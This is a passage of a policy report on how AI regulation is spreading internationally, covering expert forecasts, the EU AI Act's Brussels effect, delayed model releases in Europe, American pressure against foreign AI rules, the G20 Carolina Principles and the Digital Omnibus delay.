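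### A European panel on the spread of EU rules

A Delphi is another way to collect expert opinion. Experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, learn how the group answered and can then revise their views. Most Delphis aim for consensus, but a *policy* Delphi aims to map disagreements and the reasons behind them.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Delphi survey to study European AI governance. Of the 203 experts they invited, 29 took part, with 22 in the first round, 19 in the second and 12 in both. The researchers did not ask anyone to revise an earlier answer, and they let new people join for the second round, so the result is closer to two small surveys than to a normal Delphi. The study came out in December 2025, but the experts answered between April and June 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the White House and before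 the EU delayed parts of the AI Act.

In the second round, experts rated the statement that the effects of EU AI regulation would be "replicated widely internationally" through the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad. The average was 3.16 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which is indistinguishable from neutral with only 19 answers. The statement also gave a reason, that companies would find it practical to keep one strict standard everywhere. An expert who expected other parliaments to copy the AI Act, but did not expect companies to apply it voluntarily, had no clear way to answer. Even among these experts, who work on European AI policy, there was no general confidence that companies would spread EU rules in this way.

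The panel also rated how important different forums could be for global cooperation. Work on technical standards scored 3.63 out of 5, international agreements such as those of the OECD and the Council of Europe scored 3.58, a new scientific body scored 3.42, and a network of AI safety institutes scored 3.37. With only 19 panelists, these differences are too small to rank the four options. The United Nations scored clearly lower, at 2.79, which the study links to doubts about its effectiveness and speed.

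In the first round, only 28% of respondents thought robust global governance of AI, through treaties or international bodies, was likely or very likely by the end of the decade, although 86% wanted it. That makes their doubts more credible, because wishful thinking would have raised the forecast. Just 19% thought it likely that EU regulation would hinder innovation and drive firms and skilled workers elsewhere. Only two of the 22 respondents in that round came from industry, so this result in particular could have been different with another panel.

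### Questions that would tell blocs from a patchwork

Almost every forecast above is about a treaty, a limit or a restriction. Even if forecasters are right that a treaty is unlikely, all three outcomes remain possible.

One way to fill the gap is to take scenarios and find events that would be more likely in one than in another. *Future Indices*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, does this for US-China technology tensions. It describes three scenarios for the following five years and connects them to trends that a crowd could forecast.

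In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists. Participants worked with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI takes off and whether countries and companies cooperate. They then forecast the effects of possible policies. Five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned that the estimates had "low to moderate resilience", so new information could easily change them.

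One group's story ends in a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, the United States proposes the ban, and China accepts in order to keep its access to AI chips. The deal works in the story because China is at least five years behind and has never trained a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Chinese developers have long since passed that level, so China would now need the chips less and could ask for more in return for accepting a ban. The workshop's questions were mostly about which policies reduce risk, and they do not provide a probability that AI rules will split into blocs.

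Three questions would address the outcomes more directly:

1. Take the 20 largest economies outside the United States, China and the EU, and ten yes-or-no rules on which those three powers do not all agree. On 1 January 2031, will at least 15 of the 20 countries match exactly one power on eight or more rules, with at least four countries matching each of two different powers?
2. Before 1 January 2031, will a court or regulator in the United States, the EU or China state in a published decision that a developer cannot obey its AI law without breaking that of one of the other two?
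3. On 1 January 2031, will American, Chinese and EU law each require developers to test frontier models for help with biological weapons before release, and will an authority in each place have published an inspection, order or penalty under that law?

A "yes" to the first two questions would be strong evidence of blocs. A "yes" to the third would mean a shared baseline for one extreme risk, whatever happened in other areas. A "no" to the first and third would point to a patchwork. The thresholds in the first question are a judgement, but countries choosing rules at random would rarely meet them. A country that tossed a coin for each of its ten rules would match a given power on at least eight about 5% of the time, so at most three or four of the 20 countries would match any power this way.

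Somebody would have to choose the ten rules in advance and pay lawyers to classify them, which is probably one reason treaty questions are more common. Awkward cases also need settling beforehand. Under the Manifold question *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue*, for example, two separate government statements count as a joint one if they are nearly identical, come out within 24 hours of each other and refer to a common agreement. The third question above has a weakness of this kind, because China might enforce its rule without publishing anything.

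### How accurate these forecasters have been

Forecasters have predicted short-term AI progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions with results on several tests of AI systems. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

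In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the expert panel, held a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks, including those from AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though the questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

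None of this measures skill at predicting AI diplomacy. Test scores tend to follow an upward trend, while a treaty may depend on what two leaders want in a particular month. The treaty forecasts that have resolved so far are nearly worthless as a test of that skill. In late 2024 forecasters gave about a 1% chance to a treaty by 2025, and 11 people on another Metaculus question gave 1% to a US-China AI treaty. Neither treaty happened, but a forecast of 5% would have looked almost as good.

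Forecasts of slow political change are a closer comparison. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. Expertise may therefore help with some long-range political questions, but nobody yet knows whether it helps with predicting AI rules.

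An error about AI progress could also make the treaty forecasts either too low or too high. If models improve faster than forecasters assume, governments may become frightened enough to accept common limits sooner, but they may also see more to gain from getting ahead of each other.

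## How EU rules spread abroad through companies and copied laws

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, she has demonstrated the effect in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, and data protection. The effect is *de facto* when companies follow EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, and *de jure* when other governments pass similar laws.

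The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread abroad through both companies and foreign laws. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. They also count six countries, including Japan and Argentina, that soon adopted similar rules.

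When the EU passes a strict rule, a company first decides whether its European sales are still worth the cost of complying. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. In a simplified version of Siegmann and Anderljung's model, it sells one version worldwide if

lost sales + extra running costs < cost of keeping a second version,

where the left side covers only customers outside the EU. The fixed cost of complying drops out, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe.

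Suppose a company makes a recruitment tool that complies with EU rules. If it sold the same version outside Europe, it would lose $2 million in sales there and spend $3 million on the human reviewers that the EU requires, for a total of $5 million. If a second version for those markets costs $8 million, the company sells the EU version everywhere. But if its engineers can make one by switching off the EU features for $1 million, it keeps two versions.

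The AI Act also applies directly to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce output that people use there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts this legal reach as a Brussels effect in its own right. But an American company that obeys the Act for its European customers is only following the law. It contributes to convergence when it also gives customers in Texas the same protection.

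### Whether Bradford's conditions hold for AI models

Bradford lists five conditions for EU rules to spread through companies. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce good rules, and stricter rules than other places have. The targets of the rules must not be able to leave easily, and companies must not be able to make separate versions of a product for different regions cheaply.

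The EU market is probably large enough for its rules to spread this way. Siegmann and Anderljung collected estimates of the EU's share of the world AI market, which range from roughly 15% to 22%. The market for frontier models also consists of a few big multinational companies. Siegmann and Anderljung say such a market favours the effect, because each company has enough customers to absorb the fixed cost of compliance.

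Enforcement is less certain. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. By 7 August 2026, days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If so, about a third of the models breached one of the Act's easier duties. Czerniawski found that authorities had persistent difficulty enforcing the GDPR outside the EU and expects the AI Act to face similar limits, according to a summary in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026).

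EU rules are clearly stricter than US federal rules. Fines for the most serious breaches of the Act reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The comparison with China is closer, since China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, before the EU passed the Act. Bradford's mechanism also fails where American or Chinese rules are incompatible with the EU's, because companies must then make separate versions of their products, whatever it costs.

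European users are unlikely to move abroad for a better chatbot. Moving a developer's offices would do little to avoid the Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", because they apply to any foreign developer that places such a model on the European market, as CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out. But a developer can keep one model out of Europe, or launch it there late, and still sell its other products there. So this condition holds for users and for companies as a whole, but not for individual models.

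A company can make a separate version of an AI product for the EU more cheaply if the rule affects a late stage of development. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish between early and late "forking". A rule about training data forks a product early, because the developer may have to train a second model. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost around $4.6 million in 2020, and frontier models now cost far more. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves forks a product late, because software can check where a user is and show the notice only to users in Europe.

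The EU's safety duties for frontier models differ in how far their effects spread abroad. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the AI Office learns about the same model it sells in the United States, and anyone in the world can read a public summary of training data. Safeguards are easier to limit to Europe, since a developer could run a stricter filter for European users only. Tests done for a European launch also come too late for Americans if they got the model months earlier.

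### Two forecasts from 2022

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Siegmann and Anderljung published the fullest early forecast of how far the AI Act would spread. They based it on the European Commission's 2021 proposal, much of which dealt with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices, hiring and policing.

They thought companies were most likely to apply the Act worldwide to products already covered by EU safety rules. Makers of medical devices, for example, tend to sell one product globally, and repeating the studies that prove its safety would be very expensive. They considered the effect plausible for software used to manage workers, and possible for biometric and legal software, where customers might treat EU compliance as a sign of quality. They did not expect it for policing, credit scoring or water supply, because governments and regional companies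 dominate those fields. Bans would mostly affect Europe, since companies could stop selling a banned product there and keep selling it elsewhere.

Their forecast also varied by type of duty. Risk management, documentation and cybersecurity duties looked likely to spread because companies would pay most of the cost only once. Duties on data might or might not spread, depending on the requirement. Collecting more representative data would change a model early in its development, which would encourage companies to keep a single version, but a requirement to train on European data would force them to make a separate one.

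Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways other governments could come to copy EU laws. A government may copy the rules because it thinks they work, or the EU may promote them through international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors face the same costs. The EU may also make access to trade or data depend on similar laws. They were most confident in voluntary copying, especially of the requirements for high-risk systems, and they thought China more likely to copy than the American federal government.

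Alex Engler was more sceptical two months earlier, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He agreed about regulated products but expected foreign companies and governments to help write the detailed standards through international bodies, so the EU would not set the rules alone. For hiring and similar services, he expected a strong effect only on platforms that connect users across borders. LinkedIn, for example, cannot easily separate its European data from the rest, whereas a company that builds hiring models for one employer at a time can follow the Act in Europe and ignore it elsewhere. He was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that chatbot notices would spread to most websites, though he thought the notices would change little.

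The two forecasts differ less than their conclusions suggest, because Siegmann and Anderljung counted any spread of EU rules, whatever its cause or extent, while Engler counted only rules that the EU sets for the world by itself through the pull of its market.

| Part of the Act | Siegmann and Anderljung | Engler (Brookings) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Companies likely to apply it worldwide | Clear effect, but others help set the standards | Untested: duties postponed |
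| Hiring and worker management | Plausible, especially on international platforms | Strong on platforms, weak for local software | Untested: duties postponed |
| Notices on chatbots and deepfakes | Modest chance | Likely on most websites, with little impact | Too early: in force since August |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if the law covers them | No forecast | Mixed |
| Copied laws | Likely for parts of the Act | Moderate influence | Few copies |

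Four years later, most predictions about companies remain untested, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and the duty to label AI content and chatbots has applied for only four months. The available evidence concerns general-purpose models, company disclosures and foreign laws.

### Separate versions, late launches and withheld features

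Companies were making Europe-only versions of their products before the AI Act. After a 2018 revision of driver-assistance rules, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article that is fairly optimistic about the Act's influence, acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

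With AI models, developers have more often delayed or withheld the product in Europe. In 2024, Europeans got web app access to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, 71 days after the model's release. That September, Meta released Llama 3.2 under a licence that barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that process images.

The best data on delayed and withheld releases come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. It examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that regulation was the main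 cause in 56 of the 68 cases, a total that appears to count the EU and Britain separately. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, where it delayed or withheld 26% of its releases. Models that handle images, audio or video faced more obstacles than text-only models.

About nine in ten releases arrived in the EU on time, which supports the idea that the market is hard to give up. But the exceptions weaken the case for a Brussels effect, because a developer that can hold back a model doesn't have to change it worldwide. Refusing to launch in the EU is stronger evidence against the effect than launching late, since a late developer may still end up selling the same product everywhere.

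The GDPR was the main cause of the delays. Figueiredo (2026) reports that GovAI found no strong evidence of delays due to the AI Act, but warned that its enforcement could create barriers later. The data end in May 2026, before that enforcement began. Britain has very similar data protection law but had fewer delays. The researchers attribute the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slow clarification of how the law applies to language models. If they are right, stricter enforcement gives companies a reason to comply, which the Brussels effect requires, but also a reason to stay out of the EU market.

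According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, mainly to keep access to the European market. The code is voluntary and explains how to meet the Act's duties. The parts that require work on the model itself probably benefit users outside the EU too. But proving a Brussels effect would require evidence that a developer made a change for Americans that it would not otherwise have made, and a promise to follow the code is not such evidence.

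### Companies that cite the Act

Supporters of the Brussels effect have relied heavily on a data set from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company. Hajdari reports that the Foundation's analysis covers 2,973 companies and that 47% of the firms citing the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. American companies are the largest national group, at 35% of the non-EU firms.

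The 47% is a share of a small number. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which puts the total at 2,972 companies, found that 13% say they follow a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those name the Act. That makes about 205 companies, or 7% of the sample. Around 96 of them are based outside the EU, and about 34 of those are American. (One page of the report gives 28.7% in place of 13%, but its breakdown by sector fits the lower figure.)

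The sample is also mostly non-European, with at most 676 companies headquartered in the EU. If location made no difference, at least 77% of the firms citing the Act would be based outside the EU, but only 47% are. At least 16% of EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 4% of the others. This is some influence abroad, but much less than "nearly half" suggests.

The Foundation and UNESCO used a language model to extract the answers from public documents, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could also correct their entries. More than 7% of companies may use the Act as a guide, because the method misses firms that comply without saying so. Among companies that name any framework, the Act is by far the most cited. The next most cited are the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, which 12% of these companies name, and international AI standards,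 which 10% name.

Even so, citing a law is weaker evidence of its influence than changing a product. A company can easily add a sentence to its annual report, and that sentence may not describe anything new. Some mentions are warnings. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* describes American firms that named the Act in annual filings as a risk to their business. The Foundation's survey covered frameworks that companies say they follow, which is a stricter test, but it did not check their products.

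Companies based outside the EU are not necessarily complying voluntarily either. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but also explains that the Act covers foreign firms whose AI is used in the EU. Many of the 96 are probably such firms. Companies' practices also fall short of their disclosures. Even among those most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Researchers could test the Act's effect abroad more directly by comparing the same AI product in Paris and in Texas before and after an EU duty begins.

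### Few countries have copied the Act

The evidence on copied laws is clearer, and it shows that few countries have copied the AI Act. In 2025 Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington found that Peru had passed laws modelled on the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025 because Parliament was prorogued. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but as a member of the EU's single market it takes on much EU law anyway. South Korea borrowed the language of risk and transparency but not the heavy checks before launch. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland chose lighter approaches.

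CEPA gives three reasons. The Act is complicated because it combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law, and even EU lawyers struggle with it. The EU also moved ahead of international efforts at the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, so it had less agreement to build on than it had for privacy. And companies must pay for much of the compliance work before they can sell anything, which puts off governments that want more start-ups.

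Cost is probably the most important of the three, since it also explains why countries that share the EU's stated values have declined to copy its law. Another reason may be that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, doesn't reward countries for copying it. The GDPR lets companies freely transfer personal data out of the EU to countries whose protections the Commission considers adequate, so a government that copies it helps its businesses. Siegmann and Anderljung saw in 2022 that the AI Act would offer no similar reward, and called the route through trade and data conditions implausible for AI. They also doubted that lobbying by compliant companies would achieve much, because they had found only one EU scheme, for environmental audits, that had spread this way.

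On copied laws, Engler's forecast of a moderate influence has been more accurate than Siegmann and Anderljung's. They predicted only that *parts* of the Act would spread, which is hard to disprove because even South Korea's borrowed vocabulary could count. Their more specific idea, that the requirements for high-risk systems might become the world's model of responsible practice, has little support so far outside the few countries on CEPA's list. It is also harder to test now that the EU has postponed those requirements.

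Almada and Radu, whose work AI World also summarises, argue that the Act treats AI mainly as a product safety issue, and that countries that copy it may end up with weaker protection of fundamental rights than the EU wants.

The Brussels effect is least likely to reach China, but a shared baseline would have to include China. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to carry little EU regulation into China, because the leading Chinese firms mostly served their home market or already sold separate versions of their products abroad. They thought it more plausible that China would copy EU laws, since its 2021 privacy law gives people GDPR-like protections against companies. But China has written its own AI rules, in some areas before the EU, so it has less need to copy the EU's.

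In the United States, the effect of EU rules depends on decisions that companies can reverse. A developer that applies EU safety rules to American users has no duty to continue, and may stop if a separate American version becomes cheaper or if the American government objects.

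## American pressure against foreign AI rules since 2025

Since January 2025 the American government has opposed strict AI rules abroad as well as at home. It has threatened tariffs over foreign digital laws, put digital terms into trade deals and asked other governments to endorse light regulation. Its clearest victories have been over taxes and fees on technology companies. Its effect on AI law is much harder to show. In 2026 the government itself began to intervene before American companies released their most capable models.

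### How American policy changed in 2025

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed federal agencies to protect Americans from the technology's risks while promoting innovation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. For companies, it mainly required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

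Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The United States then declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that American officials had not at that point rejected global governance of AI outright.

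The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused many international efforts to govern AI of promoting "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and warned of growing Chinese influence over them. An executive order the same month proposed instead that other countries adopt American technology along with American standards and governance models.

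Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and he called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The United Nations launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day, and according to CSIS, no other country pushed back against it. The rejection broke with Biden's policy and also with that of Trump's first term, when the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

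By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the administration was presenting its position as a defence of other countries' independence. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes Kratsios rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". Sovereignty here means freedom from international bodies, and it allows heavy dependence on American suppliers, since Kratsios had told the Security Council that partners should build their sovereign systems on American infrastructure.

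The administration has had trouble imposing the same policy at home. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order to discourage state laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, reports that an earlier draft had met opposition from many members of Congress, including Republicans. In the order, Trump told White House advisers to seek a federal law that would override state ones, but Congress has not passed one, and a president cannot repeal state laws by order. If Washington asks a foreign government to loosen its AI law, that government can point out that several American states have AI laws, some on frontier safety.

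### Tariffs, investigations, trade deals and summits

The quickest success came from a tariff threat. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, a 3% levy on some of the revenue of large technology companies, and said he would set a new tariff on Canadian goods. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would drop the tax. In August Trump extended the threat to every country with digital taxes or digital regulations. Eleven days later, the European Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law.

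Trade investigations are slower. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign government's practices and respond with tariffs. On 15 July 2025 the office opened a case against Brazil. Its complaints included ethanol, illegal deforestation and Brazil's treatment of American social media and payment companies. In August Brazil disputed the complaints and denied that the United States had any right to judge them unilaterally. The AI bill that Brazilian legislators were drafting, partly on the European model, was not among the complaints. The case might still make legislators more cautious about the bill, but that would be hard to detect.

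A trade deal can also include a promise about future rules. In their joint statement of 21 August 2025, the United States and the EU committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees. These fees would make companies such as Netflix pay European telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. The EU had considered them but never adopted them, so it gave up little. The statement doesn't mention the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation.

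At summits, the United States can refuse to take part or propose its own text. The UN dialogue went ahead despite American opposition. All 193 member states attended the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), and the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and growth. But the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, and CSIS had warned that meaningful global governance is difficult without the leading AI country. American opposition probably limited what the dialogue could achieve more than it reduced attendance.

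None of these cases shows a government repealing an AI law because Washington told it to. One government could drop Canada's digital tax, and Canada sells about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. Weakening the AI Act requires the Commission to propose an amendment and both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states to accept it. The success of American threats against digital taxes is therefore a poor guide to whether equally severe threats would work against AI laws.

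### What the G20 agreed to in the Carolina Principles

The AI guidelines that Washington drafted as an alternative to global governance won much wider support than its trade threats. On 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and the EU, endorsed the guidelines in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 nation had agreed, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*. G20 leaders have yet to adopt the guidelines. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that they will meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December. South Africa, a founding member, has been left out of the summit, according to Menéndez's *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*.

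The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* lists 24 aims, most about research funding, testing, public procurement and skills. The text never mentions AI by name. The aims most relevant to AI law are for governments to apply existing sector rules to new technologies "where appropriate", limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and consider the cost of delayed adoption "among other factors".

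The Star also says the Principles call for avoiding new AI regulators. The official text has no such clause. Its preference for existing sector frameworks gives that reading some support, but a government could set up a new AI regulator without contradicting any of the 24 aims.

The preamble weakens the aims further. Ministers are to apply the Principles "in a flexible manner" that recognises each member's legal framework and circumstances, and the text calls on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies. The longer ministerial statement from the G20 (2026) aims only to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the Principles, which leaves governments free to act against them.

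The EU could sign without changing anything. It can present the AI Act as a law for problems that older laws did not cover, and the ministerial statement endorses "risk-based approaches", which is how the EU describes the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had also already addressed some of the duplication that the Principles discourage, by letting the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. After the meeting, however, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely.

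China's reasons were probably different. The sovereignty clause protects its control over online content, and the text is reasonably compatible with how China regulates AI, with separate rules for separate uses. The text's aims include "supporting domestic technological capabilities", which must appeal to a country that cannot buy the best American chips. The Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, was also due to meet Trump in Washington within weeks, and signing was an easy courtesy because it did not oblige China to do anything. Lutnick gave little in return, saying the same day that he saw no reason to ease the restrictions on chips.

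The Carolina Principles are closest to sham standards in Drezner's typology, because they leave rule-making to each country and give nobody the job of checking compliance. It is hard to think of an AI law that would break them. Since September, China has proposed export controls on AI and the Commission has questioned American developers, both without breaking the Principles.

The Carolina Principles may have more influence than this suggests, because parts of non-binding texts are sometimes written into law. The OECD's 2019 AI principles were non-binding, yet the AI Act's legal definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. But repealing a regulation in deference to the Carolina Principles would be harder for the EU than borrowing a definition, because repeal would have opponents.

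If governments followed the Principles closely, AI rules would converge without sharing a baseline, because the Principles describe something closer to a maximum level of regulation than a minimum. All G20 members could keep their rules light and require no safety tests.

### The AI Opportunity Partnership

A second American text, a statement on AI policy, leaves China out. The United States and 34 other countries signed it at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The summit was a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips and minerals.

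In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a document of about a page from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support "policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulations, but the statement never mentions strict regulation. A government could support this wording and still regulate strictly, because governments generally consider their own AI laws good for innovation, including those that passed the AI Act.

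Unlike the Carolina Principles, the statement combines a regulatory preference with business cooperation. The signatories plan to work together on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and to explore jointly exporting "our AI stack". A country with investment at stake has a reason to avoid rules that Washington dislikes, whatever the text requires. This could in time help form an American bloc, but it hasn't yet. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at the same summit, but the AI Act still applies in all of them.

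### Whether American pressure delayed the AI Act

The best test of American pressure is the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, four months after publicly rejecting calls for a pause, a reversal noted by TechInformed. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The 16-month delay covers stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers, schools, banks and police forces use to make decisions about people. The duties on these systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. The duties on AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery were delayed by a year. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates for both. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter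 Into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Already in force | Unchanged |
| Transparency | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a limited exception |
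| Banned uses | Already in force | Extended to AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |

The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) describes "intense pressure" from large technology companies and the American government, and Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) adds that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. Both articles rest on one *Financial Times* report, so they count as a single piece of evidence. They establish that the American government asked for changes and that the EU discussed them, but not that the Commission would otherwise have kept to the Act's timetable.

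The official reason, given in the regulation's second recital, was that technical standards for high-risk systems were behind schedule, as were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance, and that companies therefore faced a heavier burden than expected. EU lawmakers would hardly admit to foreign pressure in a recital, so the wording alone proves little. But the standards really were missing. Companies use them to turn a vague duty, such as keeping an AI system accurate and robust, into specific tests. Without them, a maker of hiring software could not be sure whether it was obeying the law.

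European companies wanted a delay too. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) reports complaints from industries including banking and energy. It also cites a survey by The App Association in which nearly 60% of small European technology businesses said regulation had delayed them. The App Association is a trade group that has received much of its money from Apple. American companies can lobby Brussels through groups that speak for European firms, so European industry and American pressure are not fully separate explanations.

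Asked about American pressure, a Commission spokesperson said that the concerns came from industry and member states, and that it was not for a third country to decide EU law, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). The EU's wider conduct gives some support to the claim that the concerns came from within. *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, reports ten packages to simplify EU law since February 2025, on subjects that include agriculture, chemicals, defence and cars. American technology companies have little interest in most of these. The EU was loosening rules in general because its leaders worried about competitiveness, and a delay to the AI Act was part of that programme.

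Parliament itself also wanted deregulation. It approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". But several groups, including the liberals of Renew Europe, complained that the package did not simplify enough, which suggests that many members would have voted for a delay even without American pressure.

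The most informative evidence is which duties the EU chose to delay, and it suggests that late standards and European industry were the main causes, rather than a wish to please Washington. The EU kept the duties on general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would benefit most from weakening. According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus even expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. The Omnibus also added a ban prompted by a scandal over Grok, an American company's chatbot. The postponed duties fall on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers as well as on American suppliers.

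However, even an EU that was giving in to Washington might have started with the high-risk duties, because the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and suspending a law already in force is more embarrassing than postponing one that is not. The timing doesn't show whether the EU was giving in, either. Between the Commission's refusal in July 2025 and its proposal in November, Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules, but the deadline also came four months closer with the standards still unfinished.

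The EU would probably have delayed somewhat even without American pressure, because it could not sensibly enforce duties before companies had the standards they needed to meet them. It is impossible to tell from the public record whether Washington lengthened the delay or helped to change the Commission's mind. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the Commission still proposes another delay, that would be better evidence of American influence, because missing standards could no longer explain it. A retreat on the rules for general-purpose models, where American companies have the most to gain, would be stronger evidence still.

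### Government checks on American models

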